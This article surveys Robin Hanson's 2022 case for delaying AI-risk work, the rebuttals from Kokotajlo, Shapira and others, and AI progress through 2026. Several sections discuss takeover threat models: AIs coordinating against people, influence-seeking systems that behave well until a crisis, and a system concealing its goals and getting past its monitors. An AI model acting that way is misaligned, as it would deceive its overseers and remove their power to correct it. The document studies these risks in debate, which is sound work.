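# Robin Hanson's "Why Not Wait On AI Risk?" (2022): the argument, the replies and the record since

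## What did Hanson argue in June 2022, and what does the argument rest on?

On 23 June 2022 the economist Robin Hanson published a short essay, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), on his blog Overcoming Bias. AI risk is the danger that advanced artificial intelligence causes very large harm, above all by escaping human control. By 2022 a sizeable community of researchers and donors was already working on that danger, years or decades before they expected the dangerous systems to exist. Hanson thought most of this effort premature. Unless AI power arrives in one sudden jump, he argued, work on controlling AI can wait until the problems are concrete. (The list of his writings in Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* puts the essay at 30 June, but a thread on the forum LessWrong, *Linkpost* (2022), had linked to it by 26 June.)

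Hanson teaches at George Mason University. He did AI research from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA, as he recalls in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012). For some years he shared his blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the 2022 essay continues an argument the two began on the blog.

### Foom and lumpiness

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI in a long series of blog posts, with guest contributions from James Miller and Carl Shulman. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the posts and a transcript of a debate Hanson and Yudkowsky held in person in 2011. In Yudkowsky's scenario, as Haggstrom (2013) summarises it, an AI that is better than people at building AI builds a smarter one, which builds a smarter one still, and within weeks or perhaps hours the resulting AI can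 take over the world. Hanson expected something more like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he pictured many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries, with each invention giving others something to build on.

Yudkowsky's scenario is called foom, and Hanson defined it most fully in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017). In this scenario, a small team has an AI system, both tiny on a global scale, and finds a big improvement in the system's architecture. The improved system helps the team find several more, while other teams and their systems improve much less. Within hours to months, this one system is more effective than the rest of the world combined at some key task, such as stealing resources or improving itself, and so it grows until it in effect rules the world. Foom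 adds the claim that one small project outruns everybody else, including rival AI projects, so a person can believe that machines will far surpass humans, even soon, without believing in foom.

Whether that could happen depends on what Hanson calls lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. Progress can be fast without being lumpy. In *An Outside View of AI Control* (2017), Hanson estimated that an economy run by AI might double in size every month, but he expected the growth to spread across the world, with no single system getting far ahead of the rest.

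Hanson has long conceded that foom, if it were likely soon, would justify early work on AI control, meaning research and institution-building before the systems exist. Law, competition, social norms and politics cannot restrain a system stronger than everything else put together, so safety would depend on a good initial design, and hence on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. He complained that foom seemed to be the main reason anyone had for hurrying, and that few people still defended it in any depth.

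### The case for waiting in 2019

Hanson explained the practical side of his view in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. He said that we will know more later and will have more resources if we save them now. Anyone who wants to spend early therefore has to show that acting early offers some special leverage.

He asked his interviewers to imagine setting people in the year 1000 to work on today's problems, such as nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. He argued that they could have done nothing useful, and that founding a field of nuclear conflict studies then would have been absurd. The comparison is persuasive largely because the gap is a thousand years. Hanson's own rule for founding a field takes the gap into account, since the time it takes to build the field should roughly match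 the time until somebody needs it. He considers an error by a factor of ten crazy, but presumably not an error by a factor of two, so the comparison helps his case only if AI is far away.

Hanson wanted some people to keep asking whether it was time to stop waiting. He thought a dozen people could do this, or perhaps a hundred if the work also advanced subjects like decision theory. He objected to abstract work in place of engineering. The designers of a nuclear plant study failures that have never happened, but they do it by taking a particular design and asking what would happen if a given pipe burst or strut broke. He doubted that anyone could do the same for a machine that had not been designed yet. He also worried that if the public heard for decades that the robots were coming, it might not listen when they did.

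Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. The estimate goes back to 2012, when he asked himself and a few other veterans how much of the distance to human-level ability their fields had covered in twenty years. They estimated 5–10%, without noticeable acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson called this an outside view calculation, one that forecasts from the record of similar past cases, whereas an inside view would use a causal model of the case at hand.

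The outside view supported "a century or more" only for some groups of respondents, and only on the assumption that progress continues at a constant pace. In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, AI Impacts ran the same extrapolation on two sets of replies. Those from the roughly 15 experts whom Hanson had informally questioned by 2017 implied a median of 372 years from 2020 to human-level AI. Those from a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, with 107 usable replies, implied 36 years. Hanson objected that he had questioned only people with at least twenty years in their fields. When AI Impacts applied that filter, the median rose to 142 years, but only eight respondents were left. As for the constant pace, 67% of respondents in the larger survey reported that progress in their subfield was accelerating.

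### The evidence that innovation is rarely lumpy

Hanson gave more evidence about lumpiness than about dates. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* he pointed to citations, a common measure of a paper's influence. When each paper's citations are divided by the average for its discipline and year, most disciplines have the same distribution. A field that advanced by rare great leaps should have a more unequal distribution, and Hanson expected that recent machine learning would not. In the 2019 interview he added the example of locomotives. The speed and energy efficiency of the best locomotive have not risen perfectly smoothly since about 1800, but the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total gain. His own years in AI had left him with a similar impression. In a 2014 post, reprinted in Panickssery's collection of his posts, he wrote that he never saw one reasonable architecture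 beat another by a huge margin, and that getting many details right mattered more.

Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that used no human knowledge of Go and played better than its predecessors. Hanson replied that one large earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed. He allowed that two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

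Hanson himself noticed a weakness in the citation data. Citations might follow the rank of an advance within its field rather than its size, in which case every field would show the same curve however lumpy its real progress. He thought this unlikely and asked for evidence. A reader of the post raised a different problem, using the first nuclear bomb as an example. Many small improvements each added nothing to the yield of any weapon, until together they took it from zero to about 22 kilotons. Steady inputs can produce a sudden output where there is a threshold to cross, and a count of citations would not reveal one. The evidence makes a good case that most innovation is gradual, but it is less help in judging whether AI has such a threshold.

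### The post of June 2022

Hanson opened the essay by asking others to show him what he was missing. He then described a default scenario, the one in which AI most resembles earlier broad technologies such as energy or transport. In it, many competing suppliers offer systems that cost about the same and improve gradually, no faster than customers can put them to use. The systems are about as specialised as human workers and displace people task by task. People deal with most problems as they appear. By his reckoning, AI made up less than 5% of the economy, and nobody had more than a vague idea of what a much larger AI sector would look like.

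Hanson next argued that people mostly help and harm one another through roles such as employer, landlord or soldier, and that AIs will do harm through the same roles as they take them over. He expected competition to keep limiting that harm. A worker can leave a bad employer, and rival armies hold each other in check. Similarly, a clever AI would face other clever AIs, and people would have AI advisers. Hanson added that firms and governments are already far more intelligent than any individual, and that people do not seem much worse off for having handed so many roles to them.

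He then turned to loss of control. If an AI that schedules taxis stops sending cars to passengers, the firm will soon notice and replace it. An AI that runs a whole firm, or an army, could do substantial damage before its investors or its government cut off supplies. Hanson compared this to the familiar problem of coups, in which managers or generals stop obeying the owners or governments they serve, and argued that the usual safeguards mostly suffice. He also saw little threat to outsiders when somebody else loses control of a firm. Cars, planes and nuclear plants can injure bystanders, but liability, backed by insurance, covers the loss. Critics soon disputed both the argument from competition and the comparison with coups.

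The insurance step requires failures of control to stay local, a condition the essay does not emphasize. An insurer can pay for a crashed plane, but not for a loss that exceeds its own means or leaves nobody to compensate. In 2017 Hanson had written that, outside a foom, such failures threaten local rather than global losses, though on a growing scale. That earlier version assumed a mostly peaceful world and named war technology as an exception. In 2022 he extended the reasoning to armies, remarking only that he saw no reason to fear an AI seizing someone else's army more than a human doing so.

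Hanson argued for delay because knowing in detail how a system works has usually been the key to controlling it, and nobody yet had such details about advanced AI. He also argued that money invested now will pay for far more analysis later. In 2017 he had also suggested using the money to improve general institutions of control, for example through futarchy, his proposal to let betting markets guide policy. He granted then that early design choices can become entrenched and expensive to change, but he thought people would pay to change them if control mattered enough.

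All of this assumes that AI will spread and advance as earlier technologies did. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead expect AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all the mental work humans do) to come in much larger jumps. For foom to happen, a few key insights must lift the first team that finds them far beyond everyone else. Hanson agreed that progress within a narrow technology often comes in jumps, but he argued that these jumps average out over a wide field. He considered "mental tasks" a wider field than energy or transport, so a jump across all of it would have to be larger than any those industries have seen. He also noted that the leading machine learning systems of 2022 were close to one another in ability. He had made the same point nearly seven weeks earlier in *Foom update* (2022), while admitting that the new systems did suggest that architecture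 substantially affects performance.

Hanson also considered the worry that today's world is stable and good only because of a fragile mix of habits, beliefs and institutions, and that AI will speed up the drift away from it. He called such fears deep and reasonable, but he thought they weren't about AI in particular, since people have voiced them about immigration, social media and the freedom of the young. Anyone who holds them, he wrote, should want to slow change in general. This reply leaves open how much of the coming change AI would cause. If AI caused most of it, a person who feared drift would have good reason to start by slowing AI.

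Earlier in the essay, Hanson had admitted he was puzzled by the many experts who reject Yudkowsky's extreme scenarios but still call AI risk an urgent project. He ended by asking again what he was missing. He asked why AI would be so much more lumpy than earlier technologies that very early work on control is justified, and added, "Or if not, why are AI risk efforts a priority now?"

### What waiting is worth

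Hanson put no numbers on the choice between spending and saving. The calculation below is a reconstruction and not his own. Suppose a donor can spend a dollar on AI safety today or invest it at a real return *r* and spend the proceeds after *T* years. Spending now is better only if

effect of a dollar now > effect of a dollar later × (1 + *r*)^*T* × *p*

where *p* is the chance that a useful opportunity still remains at the later date. At a 5% return the terms work out as follows. The last two columns show how low *p* must be before spending now wins.

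| Years of waiting | Growth of the money | *p*, if a later dollar is equally effective | *p*, if a later dollar is ten times as effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 131 times | below 0.8% | below 0.08% |
| 20 | 2.65 times | below 38% | below 3.8% |
| 4 | 1.22 times | below 82% | below 8.2% |

Over a century, interest alone nearly decides the question in favour of waiting. Starting early would win only if early work were 131 times as effective as later work, or if the later opportunity were almost certain to vanish. Over four years interest adds very little, so the case for waiting depends on later researchers knowing much more. If knowledge of real systems makes each dollar ten times as useful, waiting still wins as long as *p* stays above about 8%. But money is useful only if there are people to hire with it, and a field that takes ten years to build cannot be bought in year four.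 Over a short horizon, Hanson's own rule about founding fields therefore begins to favour starting early.

Lumpiness affects *p*. If progress is gradual, small failures come before large ones and *p* stays high. If foom is possible, *p* is the chance that it has not yet happened. In the 2019 interview Hanson illustrated the extreme case with a sudden arrival that has a 1-in-200 chance of coming in any year, and he agreed that this would seem to call for action now. But the arithmetic still supports waiting. After a century at those odds, *p* is about 61%, and the saved dollar is worth about 80 dollars even after allowing for the risk. If dollars are equally effective now and later, which is a fair assumption when foom gives nobody an earlier failure to learn from, the yearly chance must reach nearly 5% before saving loses, which means an average wait of about 21 years. However, the rule treats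 every dollar alike. The first few researchers on a problem probably achieve more than the thousandth, which is a reason to pay for a few of them at any date.

So even a believer in foom has to expect it fairly soon to have a reason not to wait, and a believer in gradual progress who expects AGI within a few years loses most of the benefit of saving. In *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* (2019), Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, traced much of Hanson's disagreement with the AI risk community to his longer timelines. When she described researchers who were preparing for human-level AI to be built within twenty years with roughly the techniques of the day, Hanson told her he had no objection to their strategies on that assumption, and that the whole issue was how plausible the assumption was.

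## What did AI safety writers answer, and how did Hanson reply?

Hanson ended by asking what he was missing, and readers of LessWrong, where much of the AI safety community writes, replied within days. The longest answer in the *Linkpost* thread of June 2022 came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had earlier published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. He complained that Hanson had argued for safety without engaging the arguments for risk. Hanson had written as if only people who expect sudden jumps have a special reason to fear an AI coup. Kokotajlo replied that plenty of people who expect gradual progress fear one too, and named the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He said Hanson should read them and identify the premise he rejected.

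### Danger without foom

In March 2019, Christiano had described two ways gradual progress could end badly without any single project outrunning the rest. The first arises because machine learning is best at pursuing what people can measure. For example, it is easier to train a system to reduce reported crimes than to reduce crime. As such systems run more of society, the gap between the measure and the real aim widens, and people gradually lose the ability to notice or correct it. In the second, training happens to produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well as long as this earns them more influence. Then, during a war or some other crisis, so many of them fail at once that people cannot recover control.

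Hanson had replied to Christiano in a post called "Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?", which Hanania lists under 10 April 2019. He treated the problem as one economists have long studied, in which a principal hires an agent who knows more and wants something different. The agent can use this advantage to extract a rent, meaning pay above what the job would otherwise require. Hanson saw nothing in that research to suggest that smarter agents extract so much that the principal ends up worse off than before, let alone ruined. This is a reasonable answer as long as principals can dismiss their agents and courts enforce contracts. But Christiano's stories are about how people might lose those powers, and economic models that assume people have them are little help in judging whether people will keep them.

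The same objection came up in 2023, when Hanson published an essay on which fears of AI are reasonable and again identified foom as the main one. A commenter in a second *Linkpost* thread thought the survey answer Hanson was explaining also covered many slow-takeoff scenarios.

### Would AIs unite against people?

In Hanson's default scenario, AIs keep one another in check. He had called it implausible that they would all merge into one system and so escape competition. Kokotajlo quoted Yudkowsky's reply to this kind of hope, which was that twenty superintelligences with different aims would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. Kokotajlo thought that AIs would probably need only human skill at cooperation to do this, since European powers fought each other constantly and still divided much of the world between them. He imagined a "Hansonian prophet" in a Native American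 tribe who expects to benefit from whatever laws keep the peace among Europeans, and turns out to be disastrously wrong.

The prophet's position resembles one Hanson took in a 2009 post, where he compared facing an age of advanced robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, he argued, but they can live well among strangers who respect property and apply the same law to them as to each other.

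Kokotajlo also argued that humans and most AIs might join forces against one dangerous AI, but that after winning, the humans would be the weakest members of the alliance and would grow weaker every year. He added that rival factions might never form, because the AIs could be copies of one model, or of several models trained in much the same way.

The reply to Kokotajlo evidently came from Hanson, since Kokotajlo addresses its writer as the person who made the essay's arguments. Hanson could believe that AIs would become powerful, but not that they would naturally form a coalition against people. He agreed that humans outcompeted horses, but wrote that horses had not built humans, and that humans had not started out in a horse society, each serving a particular horse. Kokotajlo agreed that building the AIs is a huge advantage, but thought people would squander it unless they solved alignment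 or limited what the systems could do.

He gave several reasons to expect AIs to cooperate better than people. Humans are probably far from the best possible cooperators, AIs might be able to inspect each other's source code, and the scale of cooperation has grown throughout history. In a later discussion, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, Adele Lopez argued more generally that sufficiently intelligent AIs will see that cooperation gets them more of what they want, and will be clever enough to overcome the obstacles. Hanson had long found such claims implausible, and had written that even agents with identical values can coordinate quite poorly. A program that can copy itself anywhere is also harder to punish than a person for breaking a promise.

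Kokotajlo's remark about copies is the most troublesome for Hanson, because the problem it describes requires no bargaining. If firms rely on a few models for most of their work, a training fault in one of them will appear in thousands of firms at once. Competition between those firms is then a much weaker safeguard than competition between firms whose employees have nothing in common. Shared faults don't amount to a conspiracy, though, and copies that work for rival owners under different instructions may still obstruct each other.

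### Atlantis

Hanson's strongest point was that AIs will start out as servants, inside institutions that people designed. Kokotajlo tested it with an imaginary country, Atlantis, an island empire with the technology of ancient Greece and cliffs along its whole coast, so no army can land without permission. European explorers arrive in 1500. The Atlanteans buy European slaves and hire European craftsmen and entrepreneurs, but their religion forbids them to learn any foreign language or to understand European ideas. They are allowed to use a gun but not to learn how it works. Kokotajlo included these laws to represent a permanent gap in ability, because he expects people to be able to use what AIs invent but not to contribute to the research.

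In the Atlantis scenario, Europeans outnumber native Atlanteans a hundred to one by 1800. They do nearly all the work, including management and research, and are much better with the weapons both groups own. But the change was gradual, and the Europeans came on terms the Atlanteans chose and began as servants. Hanson's reasons for not fearing an AI coup seem to apply, which would mean the Atlanteans should expect to stay in charge. Kokotajlo found that absurd and thought they would lose their power, and perhaps their lives, long before 1800.

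The story does show that gradual change is not enough to keep the original rulers safe, even when the newcomers start out as servants. It works less well as a picture of AI, because the Europeans arrive with loyalties and ambitions that nobody in Atlantis gave them, whereas companies train AI systems and discard the ones that serve badly. The dispute is about how far training can shape a system's goals, which is the alignment problem, and the story assumes an answer. Hanson also relies on people studying each generation of AI closely and learning to control it, which the story's ban on understanding rules out.

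This also doesn't show that the Atlanteans should have started work in 1500. They can close the landing places in any year, and by 1550 they would know far more about Europeans. But closure would do more economic harm with each decade, because more of the economy depends on the newcomers, and for most of that time nothing has gone visibly wrong. An Atlantean who waits for trouble before acting may well find that closure would now do more harm than Atlantis can bear. The risk of waiting too long is a better argument against Hanson's advice than the coup itself.

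### What could anyone do early?

Hanson read Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" during the exchange and saw nothing in it that called for preparation. Kokotajlo explained that he had never written the part with the catastrophe, which would probably come in 2027 or 2028. In his sketch, the story's large chatbots, already misaligned, become capable planners by about 2027, with superhuman skill at persuasion and coding. They gain influence slowly, then quickly as AI speeds up research, and some coalition of AIs firmly controls the world's future well before 2030.

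Elsewhere in the thread, a reader defended Hanson by citing Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI risk, who gave a one-in-three chance that transformative AI would not arrive this century. Another replied that the remaining two-thirds chance was more than enough to make AI the most important problem in the world. A further comment returned to Hanson's case for saving, arguing that a high chance of AI within decades isn't enough unless there is also something useful to do now.

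The best answer to that challenge had appeared nearly three years earlier in another LessWrong post, *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* (2019). It lists research problems that its author thought people could already make progress on: how to make AGI safe if it grows out of current methods; how to define being limited to one task, or following norms, clearly enough for an engineer to design to; and whether to build agents with goals at all, or only tools that answer questions. The author agreed completely with Hanson that there would be far more to do later, but saw no sign that these problems would be solved in the meantime without anyone working on them.

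The post also argues that some choices have to be made early. Some kinds of AI may be much harder to control than others. If researchers can show that one line of work leads to a dangerous kind while it is still decades from success, the world might agree to pursue another. Once working code is public, an agreement not to run it is almost hopeless. Hanson doubted that such early choices were common. According to *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, a summary of the 2019 interview, he expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late and doubted that people had to coordinate anything big in advance.

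Concrete signs are useful only if there is time to act on them. The 2019 post describes a decade or two in which AI improves gradually and everyone sees the accidents get worse each year. People try one remedy after another, but each either fails or makes the systems less useful, so work on the more powerful designs continues. Some countries regulate, while others hope that a more capable system will understand people better and cause less trouble. The author presents this as a vivid version of a standard worry, that AGI takes *N* years and the research needed to make it safe takes *N* + 5.

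Hanson's proposal to wait is safe only if researchers can learn to control AI between the first concrete problems and the point at which AI is too powerful to correct. Hanson expects them to learn quickly, because people learn more from real systems than from speculation, and to have many years to do it, because progress is gradual. Money saved by waiting can speed up the learning where many people can work in parallel, but it can't do much where each experiment depends on the result of the previous one. Early work is worth paying for if it leaves fewer of these sequential steps for later, even if most of the learning still has to come then.

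### The exchange after ChatGPT

The argument gained a much larger audience soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 Hanson restated his position on his blog and, in effect, gave a number for *W*. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. Based on earlier shifts to faster growth, such as the arrival of farming and later industry, he expected another within the next few centuries, probably driven by AI. That shift would take roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months. He thought a decade was plenty of time for the ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal alignment problems.

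A foom could defeat such testing, but Hanson listed what it would require. One venture would have to keep its key innovation from everybody else while its power grew explosively. The system would have to manage enormous internal coordination problems and be a full agent with its own plans, not a tool. He thought the new chatbots were especially unlike that. He also worried about excessive caution. Fear of nuclear accidents had led to regulation that, in his view, prevented most of what nuclear power could have achieved, and he thought similar fears had stopped other promising technologies altogether.

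Liron Shapira, who shares Yudkowsky's view of the danger, replied in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023). He mainly criticized the outside view, which Hanson used to forecast from past trends. Shapira argued that someone asked whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would drive humanity extinct would work out the physical and economic effects of the blast, rather than observe that past economic transitions took much longer than an explosion. In his view, people can tell whether a trend is relevant only after reasoning about causes in this way, so they shouldn't use the trend to overrule the causal model.

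Hanson objected in the comments that Shapira called his rates arbitrary but offered no other basis for estimating them, only an appeal to uncertainty. Shapira answered that designs capable of planning their way to almost any goal are probably simple, and asked why the path to the first of them should be long. He thereby shifted the burden of proof to Hanson without giving an estimate of his own. But Hanson based his estimate of a decade on a handful of past transitions, too few to rule out a transition of three years. If it did take three years, people would have far less time to learn between the first warnings and the danger, and Hanson's case for waiting would be weaker.

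The most useful part of the discussion concerned whether the owners of a dangerous system would notice its growth and stop it. One commenter on Hanson's side pointed out that an AI's superintelligence can't explain why its owners missed its early growth, because it is not yet superintelligent then. Another commenter replied that ordinary human failings would explain it. Companies had no good measure of a model's dangerous qualities, and nothing to halt training automatically when a model crossed a limit. Even managers who did notice might carry on because rivals were close behind.

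A commenter defended Hanson by arguing that firms track revenue closely and would quickly investigate if customers began to leave. That is persuasive for the taxi scheduler in the 2022 essay, whose passengers complain at once. It is much less persuasive for a system whose goal is to keep its position, because such a system has good reason to please customers until it no longer needs them. Hanson had mentioned hidden intentions of this kind in his March post, but as one more unlikely requirement of the foom scenario. A reader added that testing misses faults even in software without intentions. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software that protected much of the internet, went undiscovered for about two years, and Log4Shell, a flaw in a common logging tool, for about seven. Hanson could fairly reply that engineers then repaired both and the internet survived.

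### Allies, and the charge of "othering"

Hanson did win people over. The commentator Richard Hanania had been taken aback by Yudkowsky's predictions of doom when he discovered that Hanson had been disputing them for years. He interviewed Hanson in 2023, and Hanson put the chance of a fast takeoff ending the world below 1%. Hanania reports that he came away "much more optimistic about the possibility of my children reaching adulthood". Some AI safety researchers also shared part of Hanson's outlook. Alignment Newsletter's *Why AI risk might be solved without additional* summarises conversations with four researchers, including the newsletter's own author, who were optimistic that people would solve the problem by default and who also thought sudden jumps relatively unlikely.

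Hanson's critics sometimes overlook that he expects artificial life to rule the earth eventually, probably with values unlike ours, as he told Hanania. He denies that this must be a sudden catastrophe, or that it differs much from the way each human generation drifts from its ancestors. He has accused people who worry about AI of "othering" the machines, treating them as enemies because they are different. In a January 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith took the charge seriously but answered that the usual case for AI risk is based on what such systems would value and do, not on their being made of silicon.

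### The debate of July 2024

Hanson and Shapira argued for two hours on Shapira's podcast in July 2024. Shapira put the chance of doom at roughly 50%, and Hanson put it at less than 1%. Hanson reached his figure by breaking the scenario into about seven steps. In his account, a weak system must improve itself enormously, across many kinds of task. It must act on its own goals, stop serving its makers and develop values different from theirs. The people monitoring it and all the other AIs must also fail to stop it.

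If seven independent steps each had even odds, all seven would happen less than 1% of the time. Shapira objected that the steps aren't independent, since a system that had improved by orders of magnitude and had different goals would probably have got past its monitors already. If the first step has even odds and each later step is 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all seven is about 27%. Hanson accepted the logic but asked what underlying event would link the steps. Shapira's answer was a rapid rise in general intelligence within one system, which was what Hanson found least believable.

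They also disagreed about what to watch. Hanson's measure is the share of jobs that machines do more cheaply than people. On that measure he thought AGI could be a century away, and he considered it "not at all crazy" that people would still do some jobs better in 2100. He would look more closely at the fastest-changing areas if job automation sped up substantially and the companies supplying it saw their revenue rise. Even then he expected to do little in the abstract, since people would mostly have to wait for particular systems to behave in particular ways and then test those systems.

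Shapira compared this to a species of tiger that waits for the Industrial Revolution before it begins to adapt to humans. Hanson replied that people, unlike tigers, can monitor a threat and organise against it. But he conceded that an observer a million years ago who tracked only mammals as a whole might have missed the rise of humans, so the choice of what to track matters a great deal. Job statistics show what AI can do only after firms have adopted it, and a system that did nothing but AI research inside one company would barely affect them. Shapira preferred to track how many kinds of task AI can handle and how well. That would give earlier warning, but it has no agreed unit, so there is no level at which everyone would have to admit that it was time to act.

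Hanson also returned to the old argument about law, saying that people judge a foreign country by its crime rate and courts, not by whether its inhabitants share their values. Shapira asked about his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland. Hanson conceded that laws can change suddenly. He said that one of the biggest risks was giving AIs separate legal, financial and political systems, because they would then have fewer ties to people and less to lose by turning on them. By this standard, the Atlanteans' worst mistake was the law that kept them apart from the Europeans.

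Hanson's view on waiting had not changed since 2019. He complained that he never got a clear account of the scenario Shapira feared, and suggested that Shapira describe it in a short essay they could go through together. Kokotajlo had made a similar request of Hanson two years before.

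## Has AI progress since 2022 been gradual, as Hanson expected?

In his default scenario, Hanson expected competing suppliers, specialised systems, and gradual gains that customers could keep up with. These predictions can now be checked against four and a half years of AI progress. Hanson did not rule out rapid progress, but rapid progress leaves less time to learn from early failures, so speed matters to his advice even where it does not contradict his forecast.

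### Rival suppliers, general products

Hanson was right about competition, at least among the models that companies release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives it 166 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into a single scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 162. Astra led in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

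Coding agents, which write and run software on their own, were just as close in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Fable 5.1 scored 70, while Astra, two other Anthropic models and a third company's Muse Spark 1.3 all scored about 67. Prices varied more, with Astra costing less than half as much per task as the older Fable 5 for the same score. On a broader index from the same firm, Astra did no better than its predecessor, which is not what we would expect of a runaway leader.

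These comparisons leave out unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays a forecaster's point that these models are more powerful than the public ones, and that companies run them with far more computing power than any customer has. A close race among public models is therefore only indirect evidence that the companies' unreleased models are also close.

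Hanson was less accurate about specialisation. He expected AI firms to distinguish themselves by the tasks their systems do. Instead, each leading firm sells a general model that competes with the others at almost everything. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the same model as able to solve research mathematics, test software and fill in tax forms.

In his argument about lumpiness, Hanson agreed that narrow technologies improve in jumps, but thought the jumps would average out over a field as wide as mental tasks. They average out only if they come at different times in different tasks. When one model does all the tasks, a single advance could in principle improve them all at once.

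### Steps or jumps

Reasoning models provided a test of whether that would happen. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, and OpenAI introduced the first of them, o1 and o3, in late 2024. At about the same time 421 people took part in a survey about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later compared their forecasts with the results:

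| Benchmark | Before o3 | After o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | not given | 60% | 72.6% |
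| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | not given | 62% | 82% |

With a single model, the mathematics score rose twelvefold while the machine learning score barely changed. This is the pattern Hanson described, a big jump in one narrow field and little in another. According to 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice on global problems, many people in the industry had hoped that training on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, would also make models better at messier work. During 2025 it mostly did not, and models that had become much better at logic still could not reliably book a flight. One senior employee of an AI company took this as a reason to expect AGI later, because it ruled out a plausible route to sudden gains.

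The accuracy of the forecasts is also evidence that progress has been gradual, because people can seldom predict a field that moves in rare leaps. The median forecast was almost exactly right for two of the five tests and missed badly only on Cybench. However, forecasters could extrapolate progress on these tests, which nobody can do for a kind of leap that has not happened before.

Scores on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest section, have risen extremely fast, but this does not show that AI progress was sudden. The best score on these research-level problems was about 5% when the section appeared in July 2025. It was 97.6%, on a revised version of the test, in September 2026, when Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved (henry, 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, for the Chinese outlet QbitAI). Two scores cannot show whether the rise came in one leap, and a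 test like this exaggerates suddenness. If its problems are of similar difficulty, a model slightly below that level solves almost none and a model slightly above it solves almost all. The same reasoning should worry Hanson, because an ability that matters in the world, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network, may also have a threshold.

A scale with no upper limit is more informative. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that a model completes about half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. For years this length doubled roughly every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that it doubled about every 3.5 months among more recent models, which is about tenfold growth a year instead of about threefold.

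Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had managed tasks of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, managed about twelve. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, so the improvement could be an ordinary step or an enormous leap. METR's tests contain few tasks that long. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

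The best candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos, a more powerful line of Anthropic models that appeared in the spring of 2026. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could see one sudden step at Mythos and the same pace before and after. With Anthropic's internal models included, the graph shows a steadier acceleration instead. Hanson can claim this as support, but it complicates his advice to wait. Regulators, customers and most safety researchers learn about progress from releases, so they see it in larger steps and some months late.

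### Has use kept up with ability?

Hanson prefers an economic measure, and by that measure AI is still small. Epoch AI puts the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $30.4 billion a year at the end of 2025. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so their sales came to roughly 0.1% of that. The comparison is crude, because it omits Google and all the older forms of AI that Hanson presumably included in his "under 5%", and because sales are not the same as value added. But no plausible correction brings the new AI companies near 5%.

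But the three companies' revenue grew 4.8-fold in twelve months, from about $6.4 billion. The survey's participants, half of whom expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, had forecast that it would reach only $16 billion. At that rate of growth, the companies' revenue would reach 5% of the American economy about two and a half years after the end of 2025. At the slower rate of 2024, a little over threefold a year, it would take just under three and a half years. Growth this fast rarely lasts, and the calculation shows only that a small share now doesn't mean a large one is many years away.

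Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found still faster growth in early 2026, at a rate of eight times a year. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic ten times, so total growth would speed up even if neither company's did.

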